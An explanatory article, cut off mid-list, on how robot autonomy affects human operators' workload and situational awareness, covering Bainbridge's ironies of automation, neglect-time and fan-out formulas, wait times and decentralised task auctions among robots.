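# Robot autonomy, operator workload and situational awareness

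## What a robot operator does, and what more autonomy is said to change

A robot operator directs, monitors or assists one or more robots, usually from a distance. Operators work with delivery robots on pavements, search-and-rescue robots, drones, remotely assisted cars and machines that enter places too dangerous for people. These robots differ in autonomy, meaning how much of a job a robot does, and for how long, without the operator's input. With the least autonomy, the operator steers every movement. With the most, according to *Attune* (2026), a paper on how operators direct their attention, the operator watches camera feeds for long stretches or waits for an alert, and rarely steps in. Engineers raise autonomy partly so that one person can look after more robots. Psychologists who study automation have worried since at least the early 1980s that greater autonomy also leaves the operator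 less able to step in.

### The operator's tasks

*AgiPIX* (2026) presents a drone system for indoor inspection, with a screen that lets an operator supervise several drones on jobs such as inspecting the inside of an industrial building for radiation. One panel lists every robot with its connection, autonomy mode and basic health. A 3D map, which the robots build jointly, lets the operator check which areas they have covered, and a radiation layer helps the operator find hotspots. Each robot also has its own tab, where the operator can set waypoints (map points for the robot to reach), draw boundaries, assign inspection tasks or take the controls.

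An operator at such a screen plans routes, steers by hand where a planned route won't work, checks images and readings, frees stuck robots and handles faults such as a lost connection. Other workstations look similar. For example, the simulator in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) has a waypoint list, a live map, camera feeds, an error panel and an emergency stop for each robot.

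Some of these tasks are harder than their names suggest. In Lewis and Sycara's 2011 conference paper, *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, people used robots to search a simulated disaster site and marked each victim on a map. To place a mark, the operator had to spot the victim on video, find the robot on the map, work out which way it was facing, and match landmarks in the video to features on the map.

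How much the operator does by hand depends on the control mode. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2025) describes three modes for rescue robots. Under direct control, the operator drives the robot with a gamepad. Under high-level control, the operator tells the robot to perform basic actions, such as moving to a waypoint. Under supervisory control, the robot carries out a whole mission while the operator watches, confirms possible detections of victims and takes over if the robot misbehaves. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division for a team of exploration robots, but in its top mode the robots also generate the tasks themselves and allocate them across the team, for instance by bidding for them.

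| Operator task | Remote steering | Waypoint control | Robots that plan for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning routes | Operator chooses every turn | Operator places waypoints and the robot finds a path | Robots choose destinations and the operator reviews them |
| Steering | Operator, continuously | Robot, with the operator taking over in awkward spots | Robot, with the operator taking over after a failure |
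| Checking images | Operator looks while driving | Operator looks between commands | Operator confirms or rejects the robots' detections |
| Freeing a stuck robot | Operator often sees the trouble coming | Operator notices that the robot has not arrived | Operator gets an alert, then must find out where the robot is and why it stopped |
| Handling faults | Operator notices at the controls | Operator checks one robot's status | Operator checks the status of a whole fleet |

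Autonomy removes some burdens from the operator. Fabian and von Stryk's tracked robot has four movable flippers for climbing over obstacles, and they found that keeping the flippers' positions in mind on rough ground was strenuous and led to mistakes. An operator who no longer drives doesn't have to do this. But every row of the table has an entry in the right-hand column. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) draws on earlier experiments to make the general point that when a designer automates a task completely, the operator has to monitor it, and people are poor at prolonged monitoring.

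### Supervisory control and the four functions

Engineers call the arrangement in the middle and right-hand columns supervisory control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define it as a process in which a person intermittently gives commands to, and receives feedback from, a computer connected to the thing under control. A supervisor sets a goal, turns to something else and comes back, whereas a driver adjusts the controls in response to what they see many times a minute.

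In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank proposed a ten-level scale for how much of a task the machine performs. The scale is still in common use, but a single number conceals which part of the task the machine has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a more discriminating scheme. It separates four functions, and a designer can automate each of them to a different degree:

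- acquiring information, as when a drone points its own camera and records radiation readings;
- analysing it, as when software turns the readings into a map of hotspots;
- deciding, as when a planner chooses which drone should inspect which hotspot;
- acting, as when the drone flies there.

Two inspection fleets could therefore look equally automated but give their operators quite different jobs. An operator might dispatch the drones while software finds hotspots in the pictures, or search the pictures while software dispatches the drones. Much of what roboticists call autonomy, such as path planning and driving, falls under deciding and acting.

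There is some evidence that it matters whether an aid only presents information or also recommends a choice. In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007) describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants matched friendly units to enemy targets on a simulated battlefield. One aid listed possible pairings with facts such as distance and left the choice open. Three others recommended pairings, as a ranked list, a top three or a single best choice. Correct recommendations improved accuracy more than the plain list did. Wrong recommendations sharply reduced accuracy with all three of these aids, a loss that did not occur with the plain list. The loss was greater when the aid was right 80 percent of the time than when it was right 60 percent of the time, presumably because people had learned to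 rely on it.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate gathering and analysing information to a very high level, but should automate decisions only moderately unless they can guarantee perfect reliability. That experiment involved no robots, and choosing a target is quite different from choosing a corridor. Still, the conclusion is a reason to consider which tasks a robot does alone, as well as how long it works alone.

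### Workload, awareness, complacency and skill

Designers commonly judge automation by its effects on the people who use it, and four effects come up again and again.

Workload is the demand a job places on the operator's limited mental capacity. It differs from the number of tasks, since interpreting one ambiguous image may demand more than handling ten routine waypoints.

Cummings and colleagues use the psychologist Mica Endsley's standard account of situational awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. An operator might see that a drone's battery is at 30 percent, understand that the drone is at the far end of the building, and foresee that it will not get back.

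Complacency means checking automation less than its reliability warrants. Lewis and Sycara describe it as trust that exceeds trustworthiness, and distinguish it from automation bias, in which the operator notices contrary evidence but still assumes the machine is right. By this definition, an operator who rarely looks at a very reliable robot is not necessarily complacent.

Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes how it can reinforce itself, because people who no longer practise a task cannot take it over when the automation fails, and so depend on the automation even more.

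### The argument in five premises

The case for and against more autonomy rests on five premises. The third uses the term "neglect time", which is how long an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level.

1. A more autonomous robot needs the operator less often.
2. The operator therefore has less to do.
3. Longer neglect time weakens the operator's situational awareness.
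4. Longer neglect time encourages complacency.
5. Longer neglect time erodes the operator's skill.

Lewis and Sycara say that individual autonomy lets an operator neglect each robot for longer, so one person can control more robots. But they restrict this claim to robots that work independently, such as when each searches its own area. If the robots must cooperate closely, an operator who attends to them one at a time has to predict and synchronise several joint activities, and making each robot more autonomous will probably not be enough.

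Even if robots need the operator less often, the operator may not have less to do. An employer may use the free time to assign the operator more robots, and monitoring takes effort even when nothing happens. Oberacker and colleagues tested their system in a field exercise modelled on lunar prospecting, with one operator and five robots. The team completed 82.3 percent of its assigned tasks although one robot failed completely. The robots' "autonomy ratio" was 86 percent, and the operator's workload was 78.2 percent, which Oberacker and colleagues present as low. The first percentage describes the robots and the second describes the operator, so 86 percent autonomy does not imply a 14 percent workload.

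Cummings and colleagues list skill degradation, loss of situational awareness and slow manual takeover among the problems of automating too much. But they list complacency, along with boredom, among the problems of automating too little, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that complacency simply rises with autonomy.

These drawbacks may not show while the robots are working. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) covers 16 search-and-rescue missions. Operators said they had moved over time from managing the robots closely to trusting them, and one recalled an intervention that did more harm than good. An operator who leaves a competent robot alone may be doing the job well.

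When something fails, the operator has to notice the problem, diagnose it and correct it. Complacency delays noticing, poor situational awareness slows diagnosis, and decayed skills lead to a poor correction. An operator who has left control to automation and is slow at any of these steps is out of the loop.

The Patriot air-defence missile is an example from outside robotics. Cummings and colleagues write that in its automatic mode, the operator had about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision to fire, which was too little time to sort out the false targets that the radar was known to produce. In March and April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18. The US Army afterwards admitted that its operators commonly lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking, and that training and procedures were also deficient, so automation alone does not explain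 the accidents.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about chemical plants and cockpits, is the classic statement of the pessimistic premises. Bainbridge defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the direct opposite of what one might expect. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) put her meaning more sharply as a solution that makes the problem bigger.

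She argues that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves the operator with the tasks he could not automate, whether or not people are good at them. These tasks amount to watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. In studies Bainbridge cites, experienced operators moved a process from one level to another with few actions and it settled smoothly, while inexperienced operators overshot and sent it swinging around the target. After enough time spent only monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Takeovers happen when something unusual is going on, so the person taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

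Taking over also requires knowledge of how the process behaves in general and what it is doing now. People acquire the general knowledge by using it, and recall it less easily when they seldom need it. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Knowledge of the current state takes time to build. She notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time, and one who switches to a stuck robot after an hour of looking at others is in much the same position.

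Watching is no easier, since in laboratory studies Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but someone still has to notice when the alarm fails. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

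The paper bases its argument on other people's studies. It reports no experiment of its own and does not cover robots. Some of the evidence it reviews conflicts with its argument. In one study, pilots who used an autopilot planned more deeply during aircraft emergencies, perhaps because it freed them to think. The difficulties also don't all apply to every machine. Bainbridge accepts that a system should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Many ground robots can stop and wait for help in a way that an aircraft or a reactor cannot.

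Fleets also differ from her plants in how often an operator may have to step in. She allows that frequent alarms keep an operator in practice. If each robot needs help once a day, an operator with twenty robots steps in twenty times a day, compared with once for an operator with one robot. The operator with twenty should stay practised at rescuing robots while knowing less about each of them. This assumes there is time for all twenty rescues, which depends on how long each one takes and how long the other robots can manage meanwhile.

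## Neglect time, interaction time and how many robots one person can handle

The first premise, that a more autonomous robot needs the operator less often, depends on how quickly a robot's work deteriorates once the operator looks away. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich illustrate this with a hypothetical robot that has to cross ground scattered with trees and rocks. The operator gives it a compass direction and a distance. The robot goes that way until it has covered the distance or met an obstacle, then stops and waits.

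### The neglect curve

On any one leg of the journey, this robot moves at full speed and then stops. But the legs vary in length, so 20 seconds after the operator looks away, the robot will sometimes still be moving and sometimes have stopped. Averaged over many legs, its performance falls smoothly with the time since the operator last attended to it. Olsen and Goodrich call this the neglect curve. Neglect time is how long the curve takes to fall to the minimum performance the designer has chosen.

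The curve falls faster in harder surroundings. In the imaginary landscape, packing the trees closer together makes the robot stop sooner, but adding thousands of trees does not change the curve if the landscape grows in proportion. Sensor errors, uneven ground and other moving vehicles can also make the job harder. Neglect time therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the robot, and a figure from an empty warehouse would be a poor guide to a cluttered one.

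Neglect time also depends on the minimum performance the designer will accept. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) point out in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* that a high minimum forces a short neglect time. A robot that the operator steers by hand can perform very well, but it fails almost as soon as the operator turns away. A fully autonomous robot keeps performing at the same level indefinitely, though in 2005 that level was lower than a hand-steered robot could reach.

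Crandall and colleagues measured the curve for three ways of controlling a simulated robot in a maze, with 40 students as operators. Some students drove with a joystick while the robot avoided obstacles. Others told the robot what to do at the next junction, or gave it a series of waypoints. To make the students neglect the robot, the experimenters locked them out of its controls for 5 to 60 seconds and gave them a second robot or arithmetic to work on. They scored the robot by how fast it approached its goal, as a fraction of the fastest it could have gone. After 30 seconds of neglect, the robot with waypoints was still working at about 40 percent of its capacity. Under the other two forms of control, it had stopped or almost stopped making progress.

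They then tested a real robot in a condemned building with eight experienced users, leaving out the joystick condition. The robot's performance again held up better under neglect with waypoints than with junction-by-junction instructions. But its peak performance, while the operator was attending, was lower with waypoints, largely because errors in its position estimate put the waypoints in the wrong places.

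Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower, because a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This may be a good idea if the robot's job is to examine rocks along the way, but if its job is to reach a target quickly, the operator gets longer breaks while the robot gets less done.

### Activity time and interaction time

Neglect time was hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random points in a maze, gave them random goals, and timed how long they ran before they arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than the periods for which people actually left the robots alone. Videotapes of the sessions showed that people intervened sooner because they saw dead ends coming and redirected a robot before it reached them. They also set short, easy goals because they did not trust the robots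 to sort out small problems, and they spent some of the time that a robot was working watching it.

Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from the operator's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. An active robot may still occupy its operator, for instance if the operator doubts its odometer and watches it until it reaches its stopping point. Its activity may also not be useful. Olsen and Goodrich mention a robot that moves toward its target at full speed but is heading into a dead end, from which it will later have to back out. Olsen and Wood included this kind of movement in their experiments, where they counted a robot as active whenever it was moving.

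Interaction time is harder still to observe, since most of it passes in the operator's head. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts:

- checking the robots and choosing which one to attend to;
- recalling what that robot was doing and what trouble it is in;
- working out what it should do next;
- entering the command.

Only the last part shows up as mouse clicks or key presses, and in their experience it is a minor part when there are several robots. Crandall and colleagues observed some of the rest indirectly, as a delay they call a switch cost. When an operator returned to a neglected robot, its performance did not improve, and could keep falling, until the operator understood its situation again.

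Crandall and Cummings (2007) observe in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* that a short interaction is not always a good one. An operator who rushes an instruction may save ten seconds but send the robot to the wrong room.

### From two times to a number of robots

Write NT for neglect time and IT for interaction time. A robot alternates between the two, so one full cycle lasts NT + IT, and the operator has to spend IT of it on that robot. The fraction of the operator's time that one robot takes up is its robot attention demand:

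RAD = IT / (IT + NT)

If each robot takes a quarter of the operator's time, the operator can handle four of them. Fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle effectively, is therefore 1 divided by the attention demand:

FO = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Crandall and colleagues explain the formula slightly differently. NT/IT is the number of other robots the operator can deal with while the first one manages alone, and the 1 is the first robot.

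For example, a robot that can run alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention takes up a quarter of the operator's time, so fan-out is 4. If an engineer extends its neglect time to 270 seconds and nothing else changes, the robot takes up a tenth of the operator's time and fan-out rises to 10.

Olsen and Wood divide activity time by interaction time instead. The two formulas agree if the robot keeps working while the operator attends to it, as a car does while someone steers it. A factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up, so their formula gives one robot fewer, 3 instead of 4 in the example. A difference of one robot matters mainly for small teams.

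Both formulas contain a ratio, so lengthening neglect time changes neither result if interaction time grows in proportion. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might run for a long time unaided, but its operator would spend so long writing the instructions that the robot would take more attention than a simpler one. Such a robot would still fit the first premise, since it would need its operator less often and for much longer each time.

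The formulas also leave the operator no idle time, so an operator with four of the robots in the example would be interacting with one of them for the whole shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Keeping to that limit would reduce the example's four robots to 2.8 and its ten to seven.

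### How well the formula fits

Olsen and Wood tested their version on three kinds of simulated robot. One stopped at any obstacle. Another bounced off obstacles and kept trying to get closer to its goal. The most capable planned a path around any obstacles within range of its sensors. Operators controlled all three by dragging a marker to where the robot should go, and had to find ten targets in a maze that was dark except where a robot had already been. Each operator had 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to need, and Olsen and Wood measured fan-out as the average number in motion.

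They could not measure interaction time, so they divided activity time by measured fan-out and called the result interaction effort. If the formula is right, interaction effort should depend on the controls and not on the robot. Groups of eight people raced one another for cash prizes, with these results:

| Simulated robot | Maze filled by obstacles | Mean activity time | Mean robots active | Interaction effort |
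|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 35% | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 35% | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plans a path | 35% | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| Stops at obstacles | 22% | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 22% | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Plans a path | 22% | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |

This is good evidence for the first premise, at least in a simulation where robots never crash or break down. With the same controls, a more capable robot went much longer between commands. Removing some obstacles lengthened activity time by about two thirds for the robot that planned its path, but by only about a seventh for the one that just stopped. The more capable robot seems to gain more from easy surroundings, so its advantage may shrink when conditions worsen.

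Interaction effort did not differ significantly among the robots in either maze, as Olsen and Wood had predicted, but it is less clear how much this proves. The average number of robots in motion must equal the rate at which the operator issues commands times how long a robot stays active after each one. Dividing activity time by that number therefore gives the average gap between commands, so the experiment found that people issued commands at about the same rate whichever robot they had. That is useful, but it is not an independent measure of how long an interaction takes.

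Two further races showed the formula's limits. When Olsen and Wood shrank the display so that people had to scroll around the maze, the average number of path-planning robots in motion fell from 5.11 to 3.97, although the robots were just as autonomous as before. When they varied the speed of the bouncing robots, people kept an average of 4.44 of the slowest in motion and only 1.62 of the fastest, yet interaction effort was almost 40 percent higher with the slow ones. Olsen and Wood attribute the higher effort to operators having more to check and remember when more robots are moving. If so, interaction time rises with team size, and an engineer who measures it with two robots and puts it into the formula will predict too large a fan-out.

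Fan-out also depends on how hard people try. In earlier sessions, participants worked alone for a flat payment, and some made little effort. Average fan-out in those sessions was much lower than in the races.

### When robots affect one another

The formula applies to independent robots. Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if no robot can do another's job and no robot's performance depends on another's. The robots need not be identical, but in a mixed team each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. One robot that needs constant steering therefore makes the whole team unworkable.

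Crandall and colleagues tested predictions of this kind with teams of three simulated robots. They measured neglect and interaction times with 13 people. They used these times to predict how long an operator would take to collect nine goals with various mixes of robots, some taking instructions at each junction and some exploring a region by themselves. Then 24 other people did the task. The predictions closely matched the results in the simplest mazes. In more complex mazes, teams entirely or mostly of the less autonomous robots finished much sooner than predicted.

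The reason was that any robot could collect any goal. Overloaded operators parked their robots in different parts of the maze and waited for a goal to appear near one of them, which Crandall and colleagues compare to zone defence in sport. Operators could ignore a robot with no goal nearby without loss. The predictions still ranked the mixes in almost the right order, so a designer could have used them to choose a team, but not to estimate how fast it would work.

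Dependence can also lower fan-out. In Olsen and Wood's first trials, all the robots started in one corner of the maze, where they crowded one another, and operators concentrated on the few in front. Olsen and Wood call this task saturation, meaning that the task has no room for more robots even though the operator could handle more. A low measured fan-out therefore doesn't prove that the operator was overloaded. They avoided the problem by spreading the robots along the edges of the maze, which a rescue team at the only door of a building could not do. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, found task saturation again when several operators shared the supervision of the robots.

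Lewis and Sycara excluded close cooperation between robots from their claim. It is a harder case because one robot's neglect time then depends on what its partners are doing. When an operator steers a whole swarm as a single body, interaction time per robot means little because the operator does not attend to the robots one at a time. *Fan-out* describes a plateau beyond which additional robots no longer improve results, but *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), which studied large swarms of robots with no autonomy, found no such plateau in some tasks.

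### Time that robots spend waiting

Even robots with separate jobs share an operator, and several can need help at the same time. In the example, one operator can handle exactly four robots, but only if they stop 30 seconds apart. If a lost radio link stops all four at once, the last one waits 90 seconds before the operator gets to it.

Cummings and Mitchell argue that such delays make the basic formula too optimistic. They distinguish three kinds of wait. A drone waits during an interaction, while the operator works out what to do and enters the command. It waits in a queue when the operator is busy with another drone. And it waits when the operator has not realised that it needs help, which they attribute to lost situational awareness. They count the interaction wait as part of IT and add the other two together as wait time, WT:

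FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

All the quantities must cover the same period of work. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as a more conservative upper limit on how many vehicles a person can control, not as an exact prediction.

In an experiment to measure how long the waits are, 12 people, most with some experience as pilots, supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The drones flew their routes by themselves. The operators changed plans when something unexpected happened, and in most versions of the software they also armed and fired the weapons. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13.

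Waits during interactions averaged 81.5 seconds, and waits in queues averaged 35.0 seconds. Waits from lost awareness averaged 263.7 seconds. They varied greatly and made up 63 percent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 percent in the harder one. Typically, an operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling over its target, or let a drone fly into a danger zone without redirecting it. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could handle by 36 to 67 percent.

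Cummings and Mitchell recorded lost awareness whenever a drone needed attention and the operator was not doing anything else. They would also have counted an operator who sat still and thought about the problem as unaware, so their figure for lost awareness may be too high.

The participants used one of four versions of the planning software, three people to each version. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. The predicted number of drones fell least in this version, by 36 percent. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users focused so much on adjusting the future schedule that they overlooked drones that needed attention at the time. In the harder session, they lost significantly more time to lack of awareness than users of the most automated version.

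The experiment had so few participants that the exact percentages deserve little weight, but it is evidence that lost awareness can use up a large part of an operator's capacity. It varied the help that the software gave the operator and kept the drones' own flying ability the same, so it does not test whether longer neglect times cause the loss of awareness.

Ground robots also spend a good deal of time stopped before an operator attends to them. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues had 30 people search a simulated office building for victims with six robots, which stopped at intervals and needed manual rescue. In a 15-minute session without alarms, the delays between a robot's failure and the operator's selecting it added up to 1,210 seconds, more than a fifth of the six robots' combined time. A panel that showed every failure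 cut this to 933 seconds, but the operators did not search more of the building or find more victims, perhaps because searching the video kept them busy anyway.

Adding every wait to interaction time can count some of the operator's time twice. While a robot is queueing, the operator is helping another one, and the formula has already counted that help. Adding the wait is reasonable when the operator is idle and unaware that a robot is waiting, because the operator could have been helping it. Queues also lengthen as a team grows, so a wait measured with four drones is a poor guide to the wait with ten.

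### When lost awareness cancels the gain

In the illustrative example, lengthening neglect time from 90 to 270 seconds raised fan-out from 4 to 10. But after the longer gap, the operator may need more time to notice that a robot has stopped and to work out where it is and what happened to it. If this adds 30 seconds to each contact, and the operator can't attend to other robots during that time, fan-out is 270/60 + 1, or 5.5, and three quarters of the gain is lost.

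| Extra time per contact | Total time per contact | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30 s | 10 |
| 15 s | 45 s | 7 |
| 30 s | 60 s | 5.5 |
| 60 s | 90 s | 4 |
| 90 s | 120 s | 3.25 |

At 60 extra seconds per contact, the operator is back to four robots. In general, the gain from longer neglect time disappears when the time per contact grows by the same factor. Here neglect time has tripled, so the operator can handle more robots than before only if a contact takes less than three times as long as it used to. If contacts take longer than that, the operator can handle fewer robots than before, even though the robots are more autonomous.

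The first premise holds in every row of the table. With 60 extra seconds per contact, each robot needs its operator once every 360 seconds, compared with every 120 seconds for the original robot. It needs help a third as often but takes up the same share of the operator's time. The number of contacts per hour across the whole team is a question of workload.

The extra time in the example is arbitrary. In practice, it might grow with each minute of neglect, or be almost zero for a robot that reports clearly where it is and why it stopped. The time away from each robot can also increase without greater autonomy, since an operator with ten robots will be away from each one longer than an operator with four.

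### How long the operator thinks a robot can cope

Olsen and Wood's videotapes showed people going back to robots that could have carried on alone, which suggests that neglect time depends on the operator as well as the robot. The formulas so far treat it as a property of the robot. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds a new model on this observation. It splits neglect time into how long a robot can actually work unaided and how long the operator estimates it can. The robot's ability sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out. A team's actual fan-out falls further below this limit as the gap between estimate and ability widens.

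An operator who overestimates or underestimates how long robots can work unattended will keep fewer of them working than possible. If robots can last 270 seconds but the operator believes they can last only 90, the operator returns to each one after 90 seconds and can keep four going instead of ten. If the operator has four robots that can last only 90 seconds but believes they can last 270, each robot works for 120 seconds, including the 30 the operator spends with it, and then stands idle for 180. On average, only 1.6 of the four are working.

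To study this gap, an experimenter has to know what the operator expects. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two computer games designed for such research. They are based on escape rooms, in which players hunt for keys to get out before time runs out. In the simpler game, the player sends robots one at a time to collect coloured keys and carry them to locks. While dealing with a robot, the player states how long they expect it to work alone. After that, the player cannot watch the robot continuously and sees only a projected path and a countdown, both based on that estimate. The software can calculate how long the robot will actually take, because the robot travels in a straight line at a fixed speed. Every second, the software also counts the robots that are working, and this count serves as the measured fan-out.

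The second game is less predictable. Robots can carry out a queue of tasks and plan their way around walls, but other traffic may block them. When a player interrupts a robot that is still working, the software adds the time it has already worked to the time its remaining path would have taken, and treats the total as the time the robot could have worked without interruption. The remaining time is an estimate, and Perkins and colleagues warn that it may need correcting when heavy traffic forces frequent detours.

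*Fan-Out Revisited* found that the new model predicted fan-out better than the two most widely used older models, which both overestimated how many robots one person could handle. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) repeated the comparison in a new setting with more uncertainty and again found the new model more accurate. After correction for measurement error, the new model's predictions also stayed within a fixed limit, while the older models' predictions had no limit.

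This is good reason to think that operators' beliefs matter, but all of the evidence comes from one research group. Players in the escape-room games also have to put a number on their expectations, and a timer then reminds them of it, whereas someone supervising delivery robots may have only a vague idea of when to look again and no timer to prompt them.

It also complicates the first premise. If a manufacturer triples the time a robot can work alone, the operator will still check it as often as before until they learn that it has improved. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a dissertation covering three successive experiments, concludes that the team size a person can manage depends on how well the operator's pattern of attention matches the robots' abilities, not on autonomy alone. Perkins also extended the model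 to operators who command robots in groups. Group commands were necessary for the largest teams, but they left the operator less able to observe and direct individual robots.

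## Centralised and decentralised control of a robot team

Under centralised control, one planner, human or machine, knows the state of all the robots in a team and assigns their work. Under decentralised control, the robots divide the work among themselves. Neither arrangement determines how much a robot can do without help, though people often confuse the two questions. A table in Europhysics News (2026), for instance, describes decentralised control as decisions "made locally by each drone, onboard". That description covers both how a drone gets round a tree and which field it searches, but a designer can decide these separately.

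### Autonomy and the division of work

*Should we get involved?* (2025) simulates robots doing nuclear decommissioning jobs such as mapping a site or stacking barrels. It contains examples of autonomy without decentralised task allocation, and of decentralised task allocation without full autonomy. In one version, a central planner looks up every robot's abilities, battery level and radiation dose and assigns the tasks, which the robots then do without help. In another, the robots divide the work themselves by bidding for tasks, but the operator then takes over one robot and steers it through the task it has won.

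Robot swarms are a more extreme case of decentralisation without much individual autonomy. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes swarms as robots that coordinate through local rules, each reacting to its surroundings and neighbours. No robot has a plan for the whole group, and a single robot would probably achieve nothing useful.

### The operator as a queue

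In the simplest kind of centralised control, the operator is the planner. The robots don't cooperate, and the operator deals with them one at a time, so their requests form a single-server queue.

Suppose six robots each need the operator four times an hour, twice to get a new job and twice for something else, such as identifying an object in a picture. If each request takes two minutes, the operator has 48 minutes of work an hour and is busy 80 percent of the time. Requests don't arrive evenly spaced, so some robots have to wait. If they arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies randomly around the average, the simplest model in queueing theory gives an average wait of

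wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average time a request takes and ρ is the fraction of time the operator is busy. Here the wait is 2 × 0.8 / 0.2, or 8 minutes. Now suppose the robots share out new jobs themselves, so each needs the operator only twice an hour:

| Arrangement | Operator busy | Average wait | Time between contacts with the same robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 robots, operator assigns jobs | 80% | 8 min | 15 min |
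| 6 robots, robots divide jobs | 40% | 1 min 20 s | 30 min |
| 12 robots, robots divide jobs | 80% | 8 min | 30 min |

The formula overstates the wait for a small team, because a robot that is already waiting does not make further requests. But it shows why removing some of the operator's tasks helps more than one might expect, since halving the requests cuts the wait to a sixth.

The gaps between contacts also lengthen because the operator no longer hands out jobs, which was a reason to look at each robot. If an employer then doubles the team, the operator is as busy as before and deals with each robot half as often.

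Kolling and colleagues classify control by how the operator's effort grows with the size of the team. If robots work independently and the operator attends to each in turn, effort grows in proportion to their number, the case fan-out describes. If the operator can draw a region on a map and leave the robots to search it without colliding, effort stays the same for any number of robots. If the robots must cooperate and the operator has to coordinate them manually, as when several push one box, effort grows faster than their number. If a swarm is split into groups with separate orders, the growth in effort falls somewhere between the first two cases, or is possibly worse.

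Much of the older evidence on team size comes from centralised systems. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, reviewed studies of one person controlling several vehicles. In simulations of this kind, operators who had to approve the software's proposals typically managed four or five aircraft. They managed eight to twelve only when the software acted unless they objected. The highest figures are a poor guide to how many delivery robots a person could look after, because they came from missiles and other one-way weapons, which fly so fast that operators have little time to intervene.

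### How robots bid for tasks

An auction is a common way for robots to divide work. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues describe one for a team of drones and boats that searches for moving targets, tracks them and destroys hostile ones. Each vehicle carries its own planning computer, and the auction has two phases.

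In the first phase, each vehicle picks the set of tasks that would give it the highest score and bids on them. Each bid is the amount the task would add to the score of the vehicle's whole plan. In the second phase, neighbouring vehicles exchange bids and each task goes to the highest bidder.

Suppose two drones have to inspect a bridge and a jetty. Drone A is near the bridge. Inspecting the bridge would add 10 points to its plan, and going on to the jetty would add another 6. Drone B is near the jetty, and would gain 9 points from the jetty and then 4 from the bridge. Both drones pick both jobs and bid these amounts. When they compare bids, A wins the bridge by 10 to 4, B wins the jetty by 9 to 6, and each drops the job it lost.

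When there are more drones and more jobs, losing one job can change the value of a drone's remaining jobs, because the drone will travel to them from a different place. The drones therefore repeat the two phases until the assignment stops changing. The method always reaches an assignment without conflicts, as long as messages can get from every drone to every other. Each drone needs only the others' bids, not their positions or destinations. In the version that Cummings and colleagues used, four vehicles could divide ten tasks in less than a second.

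The auction in *Should we get involved?* is less decentralised because a central planning program runs it. The program announces one task at a time. Each robot checks that it has enough battery power and the right equipment, calculates its chance of failing, and bids that number. The program gives the task to the lowest bidder.

### What is left for the operator

In the system that Cummings and colleagues built, the operator no longer chooses which vehicle does a task, plots its route, decides when it should return to a target or sends it to refuel. Several tasks remain:

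- setting goals, by marking areas that need more searching and giving tasks a priority;
- identifying each target the vehicles find as hostile, friendly or unknown;
- approving plans;
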